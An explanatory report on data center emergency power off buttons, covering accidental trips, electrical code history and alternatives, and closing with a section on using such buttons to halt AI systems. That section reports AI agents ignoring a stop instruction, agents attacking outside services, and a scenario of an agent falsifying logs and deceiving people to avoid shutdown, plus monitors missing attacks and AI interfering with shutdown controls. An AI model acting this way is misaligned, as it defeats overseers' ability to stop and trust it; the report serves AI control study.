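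A person with access can also press the button to do harm, and TechTarget lists sabotage among the reasons operators disliked having one at every exit. No evidence of malice has come out in any of the cases above. The breakers trip the same way whether the press is malicious or accidental, so an investigator has to rely on cameras, door records and witnesses to tell which it was.

The people involved often did not run the equipment, and included a security guard, someone working on the landlord's wiring, a customer and a newly arrived manager. Strict compliance with Article 645's access rule might have kept some of them away from the button, but it could not have protected Cologix, because its EPO panel was in a room that belonged to someone else.

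### The 90 percent figure

People in the data center industry often say that more than 90 percent of EPO activations are unintended. The source of this figure presents it as anecdotal, so there is no count of activations to check it against.

It could still be roughly right, because fires in computer rooms are rare. Suppose that 1,000 rooms each have an unintended activation once in 50 years and a fire that justifies pressing the button once in 500 years. Together they would average 20 unintended activations and 2 justified ones a year, so 91 percent would be unintended. If both events were ten times rarer, the rooms would average 2 unintended activations and 0.2 justified ones a year, and the share would still be 91 percent.

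Operators therefore can't use the percentage to estimate how often to expect a false trip. It also doesn't show that the button is badly designed, because almost any control for a rare emergency will have more false activations than real ones unless it is extremely hard to set off. Counting planned tests would lower the percentage, and counting automatic trips like Fermilab's could raise or lower it.

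Anecdotes probably exaggerate the share of accidental activations as well. Colleagues talk for years about a manager who blacked out a floor on a tour. They are less likely to retell how someone prevented a fire by cutting the power to a smoking rack, and the company may record that incident as an equipment fault.

Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and surveys their operators, has a database of abnormal incidents that its members share under nondisclosure agreements. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) rates the database's accuracy as good to very good, well above that of press reports. Most of the incidents are near misses, which the analysis leaves out. The database may well contain EPO activations, but outsiders can't count them.

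### What the outage surveys can add

Uptime Institute's public surveys cover outages of every kind. In its *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, 47 percent of 715 respondents reported an impactful outage in the past three years, down from 74 percent in 2020. Fifty-six percent of 85 respondents chose power as the primary cause of their most recent impactful outage, up from 45 percent the year before.

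That rise is weak evidence of a worsening problem. Uptime thinks the 2025 result was unusually low, since power had accounted for more than half of such outages in the preceding years. The samples are also small. If both were random, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

The survey has no category for EPO activations. Donnellan and colleagues break power outages down further using a separate survey, in which 129 respondents could each choose up to three common root causes. Respondents most often chose UPS failures (39 percent), transfer switches (34 percent) and generators (28 percent). The published chart shows the top seven causes, the lowest at 8 percent, and EPO isn't one of them. So if the questionnaire offered EPO as an answer, no more than about 8 percent of respondents chose it.

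EPO outages may be recorded under other headings. Cologix could reasonably have called its outage a UPS failure, and its customers could have blamed their colocation provider, which is a separate category in the annual survey. The New York outage would have counted as a generator failure under the first explanation and perhaps as a PDU failure under the second, and neither label mentions the EPO button.

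Outages attributed to fire suppression could also include EPO activations. Donnellan and colleagues report that fire suppression's share of impactful outages rose by six percentage points in the 2025 survey, and they suggest that accidental activation is part of the reason. A false gas release may shut down the servers through the same breakers as the EPO button, but an operator would probably report it as a suppression failure.

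In an Uptime survey of 220 operators, 92 percent said that human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages. This figure is close to the 90 percent claim but doesn't confirm it, because it covers outages of all kinds and every sort of mistake. The most common mistake was data center staff not following procedures, which 59 percent of respondents to a related question chose. Uptime treats human error as a contributing factor rather than a root cause, because someone's mistake usually contributes to equipment failures too.

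In the 2026 survey, 89 percent of respondents who had an impactful outage said that better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. This result fits the EPO cases better, because an inspection could have found the missing cover in New York, the wrong drawing at Trinity and the unneeded control line at Cologix without new equipment.

Counts from public reports are even harder to use. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* cites new data from the Energy Incident Register. Companies have been building data centers quickly, so the total number of incidents can double even while outages per site keep falling, as Uptime finds they are. Uptime's collection of public reports, which had 122 in 2025, leaves out the smallest outages and depends on what the press notices. It would probably miss a half-hour EPO outage at a company with few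 public customers.

The published cases show that unintended activations still happen and that one site can have several. Trinity had two in about five years, and Finch's workplace had a series. These cases aren't enough to calculate a rate, which would require the number of rooms with a working EPO and the number of activations. The codes don't require an EPO everywhere, and operators have no duty to disclose most activations. Determining whether the problem is growing or shrinking would require both numbers for several years.

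### Evidence from real fires

Judging the button fairly would require comparing these outages with fires in which it helped. The fire crews' argument for the button doesn't depend on how often it has helped in the past. The Pentagon fire happened before the rule, so it isn't an example of the button working.

Two of the ten major outages of 2025 that Donnellan and colleagues describe were fires. One was the South Korean battery fire mentioned earlier, which started while workers were removing the battery. It injured people and disrupted hundreds of systems. The other was at the Ramses telephone exchange in Cairo, where the suspected cause was an electrical fault. It killed and injured people and interrupted emergency communications.

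The descriptions of the two fires don't mention an emergency cutoff. A faulty circuit stops producing heat when the current stops, so cutting the power early might limit a fire like the one in Cairo, provided the flames haven't already spread to other material. In South Korea, a cutoff could have protected the crew from live racks nearby, but it could not have put out the battery fire.

An account of a fire is evidence that the cutoff helped only if it records what was burning, whether that equipment still had power, and when someone pressed the button. Without those details, a reader can't separate the effect of the cutoff from that of the sprinklers or the fire crew. The clearest successes are also the least likely to be reported in detail, because a fire that stops at one power supply does little damage.

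Even if the 90 percent figure is exact, whether the button is worth having depends on how much damage an intended press prevents. At that rate, there are nine unintended activations for every intended one. Suppose each unintended activation costs $500,000, which is within the range that about half of Uptime's respondents gave for their most damaging outage. The button then saves money if an intended press prevents more than $4.5 million of damage on average. Lee Kaiser estimates more than $8 million per AI rack, so saving one would be enough, although an accidental press in an AI hall could also cost far more than $500,000. A small room of older servers might not contain $4.5 million of equipment. This calculation covers only property and lost business, not the value of preventing injuries to fire crews.

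## How operators remove, move or guard the button

Operators who think the button will do more harm than good can wire the room so that the rule requiring it doesn't apply, or replace the button with trained staff and a written procedure. They can also keep the button but make it harder to reach or press. The NEC has allowed some of these choices only since 2011, after a campaign by the data center industry.

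### The campaign of 2007 to 2010

Some very large companies had pressed NFPA to relax the rule and failed, according to TechTarget. In 2007 a group from the Uptime Institute and AFCOM, an association of data center managers, tried a slower approach. They found contacts inside NFPA, researched the rule's history, and traveled around the country to persuade the panel members who write the code.

Their case was based on the outages the button caused. Ken Brill, Uptime's founder, called an unwanted press "a corporate heart attack." EC&M's *The 2011 NEC and Information Technology Equipment*, by a codes manager at Schneider Electric and a cable consultant, cites industry data that the disconnect had caused almost ten times as many disruptions as legitimate shutdowns. This is the 90 percent figure expressed as a ratio. The article gives no counts, and two of its sources for the ratio, AFCOM and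 Uptime, were campaigning for the change.

Richard Schlosser, who was on the committee, told TechTarget that success depended on the fire service. The committee decided to befriend fire officials and offer them alternatives. One was to keep a supervisor on duty around the clock who was trained to shut the site down. The supervisor would meet the fire crew and follow an approved procedure before anyone went in "with axes and hoses." Another alternative was to move the button from the exits to a locked room that firefighters could enter.

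The proposal passed its last opportunity for objections at NFPA's members' meeting in June 2010, and both alternatives became part of the 2011 NEC.

### What the 2011 NEC changed

Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* quotes the older rule, which called for controls "readily accessible at the principal exit doors." A room with four principal exits therefore needed four controls, each where people carry equipment and look for a way out. The same magazine's *EPO or No* mentions a case in which boxes stacked by an entrance cut the power.

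The 2011 edition gave owners two options. Under 645.10(A), they keep the remote control but may put it anywhere the AHJ approves, inside or outside the room. EC&M gives a continuously staffed security center as an example. This option also expressly permits extra protection against unintentional operation. Another EC&M article notes that installers had already been fitting breakaway locks for years. Under 645.10(B), some sites may omit the remote control.

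Because local adoption would take time, Tom Roberts of Trinity told TechTarget that managers should ask their fire marshals to adopt the new edition early.

Older buildings also had buttons that the previous code had required. Wingrider, the authority having jurisdiction (AHJ) for a critical data site built in 2005 or 2006, asked other electrical professionals whether to remove the site's EPO during an upgrade that would double the room's power density. Wingrider had seen many accidental activations but no intentional ones, and wondered whether the code was meant to protect the lives of people in the data center or of people who depended on the data center.

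*Don't press the big red buttom on the wall!*, an email discussion among network operators, begins with a news report about the 911 center in Washington, D.C. A contractor there mistakenly pulled an emergency shutoff switch, which cut power to the phone and call-routing systems and left the city without emergency phone service for almost an hour on a busy Saturday night.

### Which sites count as critical

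Section 645.10(B) applies only to a "critical operations data system," which the NEC defines as an IT system that must operate continuously for reasons of public safety, emergency management, national security or business continuity. A 911 center clearly qualifies. Business continuity is a much broader reason, since almost any company that sells computing could say its business depends on continuous operation.

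The AHJ has to accept the classification. According to EC&M's article on the 2011 code, an emergency management director or someone similar is expected to make the decision, with the AHJ's approval. In a later EC&M article, Matthew Danowski advises owners to look especially at public safety and emergency management.

EC&M's writers disagree about whether 645.10(B) applies only to sites that also fall under Article 708, which has stricter rules for the power systems of critical facilities. The article that mentions breakaway locks includes this limit. Danowski finds no such requirement, and the 2026 text supports Danowski because the section doesn't mention Article 708.

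However, Section 645.27 in the NFPA revisions also requires selective coordination for systems classified as critical operations data systems. This means choosing breakers so that the one nearest a fault opens first, which keeps a short circuit in one rack from blacking out the room. A licensed engineer or another qualified person must select and document the arrangement.

### The five conditions

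A site without remote controls must meet five conditions. NFPA 75 has a similar list in section 11.4.5.4.2, but small differences in wording affect who can use it.

| Subject | NEC 645.10(B) | NFPA 75, 11.4.5.4.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible sites | Critical operations data systems | Any room the standard covers |
| Procedure | Approved and maintained, for removing power and air movement from the room or zone | The same |
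| Staff | Qualified people continuously available to advise emergency responders and instruct them how to disconnect | The same |
| Detection | A smoke-sensing system | A smoke-sensing system that meets NFPA 75's own chapter on detection |
| Suppression | An approved system suitable for the application | An approved fire protection system that meets the same chapter |
| Underfloor cables | The usual Article 645 rules for data and fiber cables, or a table of other permitted methods | The same Article 645 rules, or any method that complies with the NEC |

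**Procedure.** The written procedure has to cover everything the trip circuit would disconnect. It should identify every breaker that can feed the racks, including any on a second power chain or a maintenance bypass, and explain how to disconnect rack batteries and stop the fans. Unlike a trip circuit, a written procedure can't short-circuit and black out the room, but it can go out of date, so the owner has to maintain it. Errors like the wrong drawing at Trinity and the forgotten control line at Cologix would make it fail.

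It is also slower. Suppose one of the 6.25-megawatt halls on the example campus has two full power chains and 500-kilowatt PDUs. Someone would have to open 26 PDU breakers to cut the power close to the racks, which would take six and a half minutes at 15 seconds each. A working trip circuit takes about a tenth of a second. Opening a few larger breakers upstream would be faster, but it could cut power to other halls or leave this one powered through a bypass.

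**Staff.** Staffing a post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before holidays and sick leave. That cost is small for a large site with an operations center but serious for a small server room. Neither text explicitly requires the qualified person to be on the premises, so an owner might propose a telephone line to an engineer elsewhere. However, Schlosser described someone who meets the crew, and an AHJ could reasonably insist on that.

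Both texts require staff to instruct the responders, but neither requires staff to open the breakers. A procedure that left this to the fire crew would have them operate large switches they had not been trained to use. A better procedure has staff cut the power before the crew arrives.

These two conditions concern more than wiring. In HostingJournalist's *Code mandates for data center operations*, Richard Sawyer of HP argued that the 2011 NEC provides regulatory oversight of how companies manage critical facilities. A site can stop qualifying if the company cuts its night shift, even if the wiring hasn't changed, and the electrical inspector who approved the room years earlier may never find out.

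**Smoke detection.** Early detection gives staff time to carry out the procedure, but smoke is hard to detect in data centers. According to advisory text for NFPA 75, which NFPA reprinted among the current proposals, strong airflow dilutes smoke and makes detection less effective. Some detectors are listed only for temperatures up to 38°C, which the hot aisles behind the racks can reach. David Greenwald of Sandia said that full overhead cable trays can also keep smoke from reaching the detectors above them. A site with the smoke-sensing system the NEC requires can therefore still detect a fire late.

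The fire suppression system must suit electrical equipment, and either sprinklers or gas can qualify. A site with no button may still have breakers that trip automatically when gas is released, so choosing gas can cause the shutdown the owner wanted to avoid.

This could affect more AI data centers if NFPA accepts another proposal from Lee Kaiser, the fire protection contractor. It would require gas fire suppression in any room with two or more racks of at least 50 kilowatts, partly because the pipes and cables crowded above such racks block sprinkler spray.

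**Underfloor cables.** If nobody can cut the power quickly, limiting the fuel under the floor matters more. EC&M's article on the 2011 edition summarizes the condition as requiring plenum-rated data cable wherever cables are exposed to the airflow. The 2026 text is looser and lets an installer follow the usual underfloor rules, which allow cheaper grades if a suppression system protects the space. NFPA 75's version adds almost nothing, because the standard already requires all wiring to comply with the NEC.

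The difference in eligibility matters most in practice. The operator of the overhead-wired example room in the NFPA 75 city could omit the button by meeting the five criteria, even if the room only ran a company's payroll. The operator of the raised-floor room in Ohio would also have to persuade the AHJ that the room's work was critical.

### Wiring the room to avoid the rule

Because Article 645 is optional, an owner who runs cables overhead under the general wiring rules can usually leave out the button without meeting any of these conditions. In *EPO Requirement for UPS Rooms*, an engineer posting as Shujinko asked electrical professionals whether a UPS room needed one. One reply said that no competent data center designer now thinks the small savings from Article 645 are worth the liability of an EPO. Another reply called the requirement an "urban legend" outside that article.

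Many people still believe that Article 645 automatically applies to any room full of computers. Mission Critical quotes Gary Jones, an instructor with the International Association of Electrical Inspectors, who said that inspectors, contractors and engineers all needed reminding that it doesn't. In *Understanding the 2026 NEC Changes to Article 645*, a building official posting as jar546 confirmed that the new edition still allows these rooms to follow the general wiring rules instead. The official also admitted to having wrongly enforced the disconnect rule for years. Designers argued, but none of them pointed out that their wiring already met the general rules. Some existing buttons were probably installed because neither the inspector nor the designer understood the code.

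The confusion also affects small rooms. In *emergency power off for it rooms when required*, jlg16 wanted to avoid an EPO in a small room with no raised floor but believed the NEC would then require a shutdown plan. The plan is one of the 645.10(B) conditions, so it doesn't apply to a room outside Article 645.

This approach doesn't work where another rule requires a disconnect. The reply about competent designers also said that its writer knew of no US jurisdiction that had adopted NFPA 75, but UL Solutions reports that some have. An owner who relied on that advice in one of those places could still need a disconnect, and an insurer might ask for one anywhere. The room may also come to depend on Article 645 later if staff start running equipment cords or cheap data cable under a raised floor.

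Avoiding Article 645 altogether gives firefighters the least help. A site that goes without a button under 645.10(B) must provide a procedure for cutting power and someone to explain it to them. The NEC requires neither of a site outside Article 645, although a careful operator would provide both.

### Locked rooms and covers

An owner who keeps the button can put it somewhere less exposed, such as a locked room. Schlosser compared this to an elevator closet or electrical room, which only authorized people can enter. A locked room would have stopped the unescorted customer in Seattle who pushed a button. It doesn't stop people who have access, such as the contractor at the Washington 911 center, and it can delay a crew that lacks the key or has to cross a smoky corridor. The button must be readily accessible to emergency responders in a fire, so the owner has to give the fire department a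 reliable way in.

A hinged cover protects the button from an elbow or a stack of boxes, as long as it stays in place. In the network operators' discussion, one participant recalled a technician whose backpack knocked a cover off. The technician panicked and set off the shutdown while putting the cover back. At Backblaze, a slammed door opened the cover, and in New York the cover was missing.

The wrong kind of cover is worse than none. The one at Tony Finch's workplace was a latch, which holds the button down after someone presses it but doesn't stop them from pressing it. Buyers can easily confuse latches with protective covers. Testing the cover with the breaker coils disconnected would reveal the mistake without shutting down the room.

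Covers also do little against someone who means to press the button. Another participant described a disgruntled employee who hit a UPS disconnect on the way out. The company then fitted a glass cover with a hammer to break it. Breaking the glass takes longer than lifting a flap and makes it hard to claim an accident, but it wouldn't stop a determined person. Firefighters can still get through it quickly, as they can with a breakaway lock.

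### Two-step controls, zones and bypasses

Some operators want a control that requires two actions, such as turning a key and then pressing a button, or pressing two buttons at once. In a normally open loop, the installer wires the two contacts in series, so current flows only when someone operates both. In a normally closed loop, the installer wires them in parallel, so the loop stays closed until both have opened. In either arrangement, the control fails if one contact doesn't move. Requiring a second action guards against accidental use, but a break in the wire that both contacts share will still trip a normally closed loop. The second action also makes the control harder for a firefighter to work out in thick gloves and poor light.

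Zones limit how much a mistaken press turns off. The 2011 NEC defined a zone as a physically identifiable area of the room with its own power and cooling. EC&M suggests that some enclosed aisles or container-like "pods" might qualify.

An operator can split one room into two equal zones, each with its own button. If each button is as likely to be hit by accident as the original was, the room will have twice as many accidental shutoffs, each cutting half as much rack power. The average loss over the years is unchanged, but the worst single accident is smaller. Firefighters also have to press the right button, so the labels must match what they can see from the door.

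An operator can also put a bypass on the EPO circuit, usually a key switch that disconnects the button from the breaker coils. This is separate from the maintenance bypass around a UPS. EC&M lists short circuits during maintenance among the common causes of false trips, so it makes sense to bypass the EPO while electricians work on its wiring. During that time, someone should be ready to open the breakers by hand. The electricians may forget to turn the key back when they finish, which leaves a button that looks normal but does nothing. An indicator in the control room, or a key that can't be removed while the bypass is on, makes this less likely.

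A permanent bypass like Trinity's goes further, because the site then relies on trained people instead of a button.

### A button that waits for the fire alarm

Network operators discussed a more radical change in July 2007. Leo Bicknell had complained to power designers that all the redundancy in a large facility was useless if one button could turn everything off. Radabaugh (2007), in *Why do we use facilities with EPO's?*, suggested linking the EPO to the fire alarm so that the button would work only when the building already had an active alarm.

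The 1,000 rooms in the earlier example have a total of 20 unintended presses and 2 justified ones a year. As a rough estimate, if the fire alarm in each room is active for 10 hours a year and unintended presses happen at random times, the interlock would block all but about one unintended press every 44 years. But if the alarm hasn't sounded by the time someone presses the button in 5 percent of real emergencies, the interlock would also block a justified press about once every ten years, leaving the power on.

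That probably overstates how much the interlock helps. People are more likely to press buttons while an alarm is sounding. The guard at Backblaze did so, although the noise there came from the cover, not a fire detector. The 5 percent is also a guess. A person who sees a rack smoking may reach the button before the smoke reaches a detector, and an electric shock or a burst pipe may never set off a fire alarm. A saboteur could trigger the alarm first.

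If the interlock sits beside the button, a short circuit further along the wire can still trip the breakers. An interlock at the relay panel would block that fault as well, but a failure there would disable every button connected to the panel.

The code permits additional means of preventing unintentional operation, so an AHJ could approve such a design. The AHJ could also object that a button that does nothing until a detector responds isn't readily available in a fire. For rooms where a fire could open the sprinklers before anyone discovers it, NFPA 75's advisory text recommends automatic detection that cuts the power without waiting for a person, which is the reverse of Radabaugh's idea.

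### What firefighters lose, and what they gain

A fire crew wants to know that the racks have no power before it goes in, and opening the main breaker doesn't guarantee that. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* points out that firefighters don't have time to study complex electrical diagrams during an emergency. A control by the door lets the first person to arrive cut the power without understanding the system or finding someone who does.

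Cutting the power also changes how the crew can fight the fire. In the US, a fire in energized electrical equipment is Class C, and one in ordinary material such as paper or plastic cable insulation is generally Class A. EC&M accepts that someone must still remove the power to turn a Class C fire into a Class A fire, so that the crew can put it out safely. It disagrees with the older rule only about how to remove the power.

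Fire crews lose time when staff have to lead them to the breakers, and they depend on a qualified person who may be hurt, may have evacuated by another exit, or may be new to the site. Schlosser told TechTarget that fire officials considered the change "a big step backwards from a life safety perspective." Schlosser was negotiating for the industry and had no reason to exaggerate the objection, so the account is fairly good evidence that it was serious.

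The reply is that trained staff can do things a button can't. They can cut power to the right part of the room before the fire crew arrives, and normally before the sprinklers open. They can also check that the racks are off and warn the crew about batteries that are still live. If the button by the door doesn't disconnect a bypass or a rack battery, the crew may press it and walk in believing that all the power is off.

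An advisory note in NFPA's 2023 revisions says that fewer incidents require responders to enter data centers than many other kinds of building. It urges operators and fire departments to cooperate closely because some sites support 911 service and responders' radios may interfere with computer equipment. One operator in the email discussion had seen a security guard's walkie-talkie release the fire suppression gas and cut the machine room's power.

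Because these emergencies are rare, each unwanted outage is harder to justify, but a given fire crew may also never have entered a data center. This strengthens the case for joint drills, which the five conditions don't require. Where staff are always present and practice with the local fire department, their procedure is probably safer than an untested button. For a site that is empty at night, the button is the better choice. A large site can have both by putting the control in its staffed security center, where the person who meets the crew can also operate it.

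### From a button to a procedure

Newer sites have less reason to install a button than older ones did. Overhead cabling removes the need for Article 645's wiring allowances, and large operators often have people on duty around the clock. It is unclear how many sites have gone without a button, because companies rarely publish their shutdown arrangements. The claim that good designers avoid the EPO comes from a forum reply.

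Charles Macaulay of Microsoft has proposed that the next NFPA 75 extend the disconnect rule to UPS units outside the computer room. The proposal is partial evidence of what a large operator will accept, and it suggests that Microsoft does not want the rule abolished. It would not commit Microsoft to buttons, though, because the alternative for staffed sites would still satisfy the rule.

When a procedure replaces the button, cutting the power depends on a document and what the people on shift know, rather than on a labeled control on the wall. A visitor to a modern data center may therefore find no red button, even though the staff can shut down any hall in the building.

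## Whether the existing button could shut down an AI system on purpose

No one is known to have cut the power to a data center to stop an AI system. When AI agents misbehaved in 2026, people stopped them with software. Summer Yue, who works on agent safety at Meta, told an agent to stop deleting emails in bulk, but it continued until she did "the digital equivalent of pulling the plug", according to Fortune (2026). CyberScoop reported that agents being tested at OpenAI broke into a service that stores software packages, and that the company took the service offline and revoked credentials.

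The evidence on the EPO in this role is therefore indirect. Manuals and accidental activations show what the equipment does when someone presses the button, but we can only infer how people would use it against an AI system. Suppose someone has decided that the computing in a facility must stop now.

### Finding the button, or all of them

There may be no button, especially in a newer hall with overhead wiring or staff on duty around the clock. An official planning for this emergency would have to ask each operator whether there is one.

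If the example campus has buttons, each one normally cuts power to a single room or zone, so stopping the whole campus would take all 96. Stopping only part of it requires knowing where the AI is running. Firefighters can follow smoke to the right zone, but a program gives no visible sign of its location. The scheduling software records which machines run which job, and it can also move a job from one hall to another. If the staff no longer trust that software, the safe choice is to cut power to every zone it manages.

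Pressing the button would also stop work unrelated to the AI system. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), note that unplugging a whole data center does harm if it also houses other important computing, and they advise housing the two separately. They also describe unplugging only the AI chips or servers. An EPO can't do that unless the operator has put the AI machines in their own zones.

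Rack batteries are less of a problem here than in a fire. Firefighters need the power in a rack to be off before they touch it, whereas someone who wants to stop a computation can often wait the few minutes until the batteries run down. The delay matters if the system is sending copies of itself elsewhere. Staff could prevent the copying by first disconnecting the building's outside network links, provided they find all of them.

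### Minutes to reach it, days to decide

Pressing the button trips the breakers in about a tenth of a second. Reaching it takes seconds or minutes, and deciding to press it can take far longer.

The OpenAI incident gives the best evidence on this. According to CyberScoop, a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on June 27, 2026, but OpenAI let the run continue and took the compromised service offline only when it failed on July 4. An EPO trips in about a tenth of a second, but the service stayed online for seven days after the warning. The agents also attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI didn't realize until July 20 that its own agents were responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Even a button beside every rack wouldn't have helped during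 those four days, because OpenAI didn't know the attack had come from its own machines.

OpenAI now requires responders to pause an activity that triggers a monitoring alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI says its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If the new rule works as planned, it will save much more time than a faster breaker could.

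Using the button still depends on staff noticing the problem. Axios reports a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. The attacks were designed for the test, so the result isn't a detection rate for real incidents, but it shows that staff may not know they have a reason to press the button.

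### Who may press it

UC San Diego tells users of its server room to contact staff in the adjacent hallway if they see a danger to people, and to press any EPO button without hesitating if no staff are available. Its examples of danger are fire, smoke and water flowing into the room. An AI system attacking computers in another city doesn't put anyone in the room in danger, so pressing the button for that reason would go beyond these instructions.

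In a leased hall, the company running the AI may not control the power. At a typical colocation site, the landlord operates the electrical system, a tenant owns or rents the servers, and the model may come from a third company. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased capacity. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent or the hardware.

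The landlord's staff could stop that agent if they had a working button for its zone. But they would know less about the agent than anyone else involved, and cutting the power could also black out other tenants, who might sue. Colgan and colleagues note that an operator might be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could force an unwilling operator to act, but getting one takes time.

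A fire official couldn't necessarily order the shutdown either. The NEC and NFPA 75 require remote controls that emergency responders can reach in a fire, but they don't authorize anyone to use those controls for other reasons. Some building codes let officials disconnect a building's utility service to remove an immediate hazard to life or property. An official could argue that a dangerous AI system is such a hazard, but that reading is untested, and a landlord could challenge it.

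Disconnecting the utility wouldn't stop the computers anyway, because these sites can keep working on backup generators. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told East Coast data centers to do this so that households could have more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). Colgan and colleagues mention two other recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and ran on backup power. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control.

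The EPO cuts power between the batteries and the racks, so backup power can't keep the servers running. But officials who can order the utility to disconnect a site may still need the operator's cooperation or a court order to get someone to the button inside.

Making the button easier to use would create a risk of misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists unanswered questions about a national or international off switch, including who should control it and how to keep unauthorized people, or a misaligned AI, from using it against others. The EPO has hardly any protection against such misuse. Its designers wanted the nearest person to be able to press it, so anyone who gets into the room can.

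### Whether the AI system could interfere

The button's main advantage is that it doesn't depend on the computers it turns off. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which tests ways of halting AI agents from outside, describes a kill switch as part of the surroundings of the process it stops, like an emergency stop in a factory. A plain EPO loop fits that description because it runs no software that a program on the racks could change.

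Many operators monitor their UPS units, breakers and cooling over a network, and some can also operate them that way. If the shutdown command passes through networked controls, someone who has taken over those controls might be able to block the command, trigger it falsely or restore the power afterward. The Triton malware, discovered in 2017, attacked the safety controllers that shut down an industrial plant in dangerous conditions.

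NFPA 75 may get rules on this. In January 2026, Joshua Griffith of the US Army Corps of Engineers proposed a new chapter on cybersecurity, which NFPA included among the proposals for the next edition. Most of the wording comes from a chapter drafted for NFPA's health care facilities code. It would apply where another law, code or part of the standard required cybersecurity, and its main provisions are these:

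- Owners would have to separate the networks for different kinds of system, such as electrical and cooling controls on one side and customers' computers on the other.
- They would have to protect unused data ports and either enclose cables in public areas or protect them as a risk assessment required.
- Someone would have to review login credentials every year, and immediately when a person with administrator access leaves.
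- Existing sites would use a risk assessment to decide how to carry out the rules.

Equipment that can't connect to a network and doesn't accept uploaded software settings would be exempt from any minimum level of cybersecurity. A plain EPO loop would qualify, but a networked UPS on the same circuit would not. This would give owners who want a simple way to comply a reason to keep the shutdown circuit off the network.

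Griffith's stated concern is that a cyberattack could make a data center unavailable, for instance by cutting a hospital off from its patient records. The proposal doesn't mention the disconnect and isn't meant to preserve a way of stopping AI, but separating the networks would help with that as well as with preventing outages. The draft needs work because it makes the AHJ responsible for quarterly threat reviews and access logs, which look like jobs for the owner.

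*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) argues that an automatic AI shutdown mechanism should disconnect the system by default if someone compromises the mechanism. A normally closed emergency power off loop comes close to this. A normally open loop, which operators worried about outages tend to prefer, is weaker for this purpose unless a panel monitors the wire.

Even a loop that works perfectly depends on a person to trigger it, and that person's information may come from the AI system itself. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. In their scenario, the agent uses false logs to keep the firm from learning that anything is wrong, and it never touches the breakers.

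### Whether it stays off

A latching button and tripped breakers keep the power off until someone resets them. UC San Diego requires a key for the reset, and staff must first confirm that they have dealt with whatever caused the shutdown. Both rules are useful against an AI system, which can't turn a key, but they are local choices that the NEC doesn't require. Someone with access and a working knowledge of the equipment can usually restore the power.

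Gruetzemacher suggests a stricter rule for large power plants and grids: people should be able to shut them down physically, by a method no cyberattack alone can block, and restarting them should require two people to authenticate in person. A data center could apply the same idea by requiring two reset keys, one held by the operator and the other by an outside body. This would help prevent an employee under pressure from restoring power alone, but it would also lengthen the outage after every accidental press.

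Mistakes can also end a shutdown. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took offline in 2016, 16 hours after release, because users had taught it to produce offensive messages. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing. A tripped breaker makes this kind of mistake less likely because someone has to go to the equipment to reset it, but the people who do so may not know why it tripped.

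The model's weights stay on disk, so servers may automatically load them again and resume the same work when the power returns. Gruetzemacher warns that relaxing a shutdown before removing the threat exposes everyone to it again, and proposes that AI data centers restart in a restricted "safe mode" while staff check them. With ordinary equipment, staff could achieve part of this by unplugging the network and storage before they reset the breakers.

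An abrupt cut also makes the investigation harder, because it can erase the instructions an agent was following. Logs saved to disk survive, but in the leased-hall scenario the agent had falsified them.

### A training run in one building

Suppose a training run fills one 50-megawatt building on the example campus and doesn't use the rest of the campus. The building has eight halls and 16 zones, each with its own button. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) calls it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down AI systems confined to data centers. This case is easier still because everyone knows which building to go to.

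As in the four-hall example, the first press would normally stall the whole run, but the software might restart it on the 15 zones that still had power. Staff would have to press all 16 buttons to be sure the run stayed stopped.

If it takes two minutes to reach the first button and one minute to walk to each one after that, one person could press all 16 in 17 minutes, and four people with four buttons each would need five. If the building had no buttons, and each hall had 26 PDU breakers as in the earlier example, the staff would have to open 208 breakers. At 15 seconds each, four people would need 13 minutes, not counting the walking. Opening larger breakers upstream would be quicker if the team knew which ones would leave power no other path to the racks.

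The operator can probably end the run faster with a command to the scheduling software, which would also let it save a final checkpoint. The buttons are useful if the command doesn't work or if nobody trusts the software's report that the job has ended. A physical power cut is easier to check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an outsider could confirm one by measuring the building's power draw and accounting for any on-site generation, or possibly by thermal imaging.

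The run may not stay stopped. If another building has a copy of the last checkpoint and enough free machines, the company could restart the run there the same day. Otherwise someone would first have to restore power to the storage or move the drives.

The accidental activations described earlier show that one press can black out everything on a circuit. One dark zone would stall the rest, judging by how synchronized training works. The walking times are assumptions, and a real drill would give better estimates.

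### A model served from many sites

Now suppose the model has finished training and answers users from 20 sites belonging to three cloud companies, with a complete copy at each site. Pressing the right buttons at one site would stop the model there, but the software that distributes requests would send users to the other 19. Some users might notice slower answers.

To stop the model by cutting power, people at all 20 sites would have to act. If each site independently had a 95 percent chance of succeeding within the hour, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 36 percent. At 99 percent per site, it would be 82 percent. In the first case, only one site would fail on average, but one remaining copy may be enough for an agent to continue its work or make more copies.

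Axios writes that "there's no single plug to pull" to shut down AI. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* illustrates the practical difficulty with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. OpenAI would have had to turn off ChatGPT, several services for programmers and any experimental copies inside the company. Microsoft would have had to act too, because it ran its own versions. Someone could easily have overlooked a copy that no one had cataloged.

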